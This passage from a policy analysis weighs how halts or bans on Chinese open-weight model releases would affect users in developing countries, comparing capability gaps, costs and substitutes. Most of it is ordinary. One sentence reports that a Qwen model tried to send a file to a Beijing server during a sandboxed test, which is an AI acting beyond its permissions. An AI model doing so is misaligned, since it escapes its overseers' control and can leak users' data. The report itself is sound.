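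The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent. The removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase, and the published model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. Anyone who has the weights and some attack data could try to train the missing skills back in.

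Z.ai instead gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights to the public, because its engineers found that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected during the later stages of training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This gave some defenders a head start, but the public still got a strong hacking tool. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 completed 50 of 410 attempted exploits and Claude Mythos Preview completed 56.

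Beijing wanted controls partly because it feared Mythos, and a Chinese company has now published a model, GLM-5.3, that comes close to an early version of Mythos on this test. The draft's ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code could cover GLM-5.3's successors, though the draft does not name the model.

Moonshot's method is more promising for developing countries because it tries to separate the dangerous skill from the useful ones. K3.1 Pro lost some hacking ability but still improved at coding and financial research. An 81 percent score is unlikely to reassure officials yet, but if the method works better next time, they would have less reason to withhold a whole model.

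### What users keep if releases stop

Downloaded models would keep working after a halt. Users would also keep their rights under the licence that came with the weights, and anything they had built on the models, such as Sunflower's Ugandan translations. Interconnects points to "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

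Keeping a copy is also much cheaper than running one. Kimi K3's weights total 1.56 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard disk. Downloading them takes about a week over a steady connection of 20 megabits a second. A university in Lusaka that could not afford the three servers needed to run the model could still store it, in case a regional cloud company later wanted to host it.

The losses would come more slowly. Users would stop receiving fixes, for example. In October the Canadian company Cohere said that Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to Stan. A user worried about such behaviour would normally wait for a corrected version, but after a halt would have to block the connection or retrain the model. Users would also lose the developer's help, and makers of new chips and software might eventually stop supporting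 old models.

The biggest loss from a halt in open releases would be better successor models, but outsiders could produce some of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the later stages of training). Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training. Anyone with the base model, enough chips and good practice tasks can attempt the same. The American coding company Cursor has already used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Few organisations in poor countries could pay for work on that scale, so most would depend on a richer company to do it and publish the result.

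### How far behind users would fall

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests on one scale, and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

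Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka's figure is therefore probably optimistic for someone with an unusual task. It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But in May, CAISI found that the overall gap was widening, according to *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

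The gap for any one model grows by one day each day, and only a new release shortens it. If nobody published anything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro for a year, the gap would be 458 days (93 + 365), or about 15 months, on 3 December 2027.

If Chinese releases stopped, another developer would probably still release an open-weight model that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 when it came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached that level. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score of 337 on 1 September. If American open-weight models stayed 175 days behind, one would reach 337 in late February 2027. This is a rough guess from a single model, but it suggests that a complete Chinese halt would leave the best open-weight models about six months behind at release instead of two or three.

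| What Beijing does | What Chinese companies still publish | Gap at release for the best open-weight model | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets releases continue after registration | Whatever they choose to | Two to three months | Hardly anyone |
| Holds back only models above the thresholds | Small and medium-sized models | Probably three to six months | Hosting companies, programmers and network defenders |
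| Holds back all new leading models | Small models, perhaps | About six months, if American companies keep up | The same users, and teams that need a large base model for a neglected language |

Events since October most resemble the first case. The second case would be stricter than the draft, which would let companies publish restricted models under a simplified licence. Its effect would depend on which threshold officials enforced. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and comes within 14 points of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a Chinese company could stay below the 2-trillion-parameter limit and still publish a very good model.

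The top-ten test could be much stricter, or hardly matter, depending on the ranking used. In October, only Claude Opus 5.5 beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on another Artificial Analysis index. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they handle real users' tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). It would meet the test under the first ranking but not the second.

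Alibaba's plan for Qwen4 already resembles the second case, with a closed flagship and open smaller models. That arrangement would meet the needs of most of the documented projects in Africa. Even in the third case, companies could use their unpublished flagships to train better small models and publish those. A translation project in Kampala would suffer most if Alibaba and its rivals stopped publishing small models, but nothing in the draft pushes them to do so.

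### Who could fill the gap

Amazon's Ergo and the French company Mistral's Large 4, whose weights came out in late October, are the most obvious substitutes for a large Chinese model. Both are smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro and so cheaper to run locally. The costs below use the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a service that answers a million questions a month.

| Model | Progress Index score | Parameters | Memory when compressed | Rough monthly cost, run locally |
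|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | $26,000 (three servers) |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | $10,700 (one server, a tight fit) |
| Mistral Large 4 | Below 337 | About 1 trillion | 500 GB | $10,700 (one server) |

For a ministry that wants to run a strong model on its own premises, Ergo may already be the better choice. It costs less than half as much to run as Kimi and trails it by about three months. However, The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. On Amazon's own test, Ergo completed 65 percent of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85 percent at ten times the cost.

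Small models have more suppliers. Google publishes Gemma, Nvidia publishes a fast 30-billion-parameter Nemotron, and the South Korean company Motif Technologies publishes Motif-3 under an MIT licence. Brand and Lambert found Motif-3's scores impressive for its size.

These companies could stop publishing too. Amazon wants to sell cloud services, as Alibaba does, and Washington could restrict American models again, as it did in June. Today a developer in Dakar who loses one country's new models can turn to the other's. A Chinese halt would remove that choice for large open-weight models, leaving American companies and Mistral as the main suppliers.

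### A possible American ban

Washington might restrict Chinese models before Beijing does. In late July the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a severe cyberattack and protect the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an open letter defending open weights. Forlini points out that they had business reasons to sign. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that open models run on.

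Anthropic did not sign the letter, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective. He preferred to limit chip exports to China, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and test every powerful model more strictly. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

An American ban on Chinese models could affect users in third countries, because many of them get the models through American companies. Hugging Face distributes the weights, OpenRouter sells access to the models, and American clouds host them. A ban would not stop a server in Lusaka from running Qwen, but if it covered those services, a developer in Kampala would have to download the weights from a Chinese site and find a host elsewhere. A Kenyan software company with American customers might have to remove Chinese models from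 its product. Hugging Face was still distributing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so no ban had stopped it from doing so by then.

Amodei's alternatives would leave the models available to download. But if chip limits and a crackdown on distillation slowed Chinese developers as intended, the next Kimi or Qwen would be weaker or arrive later, including for users in Lusaka.
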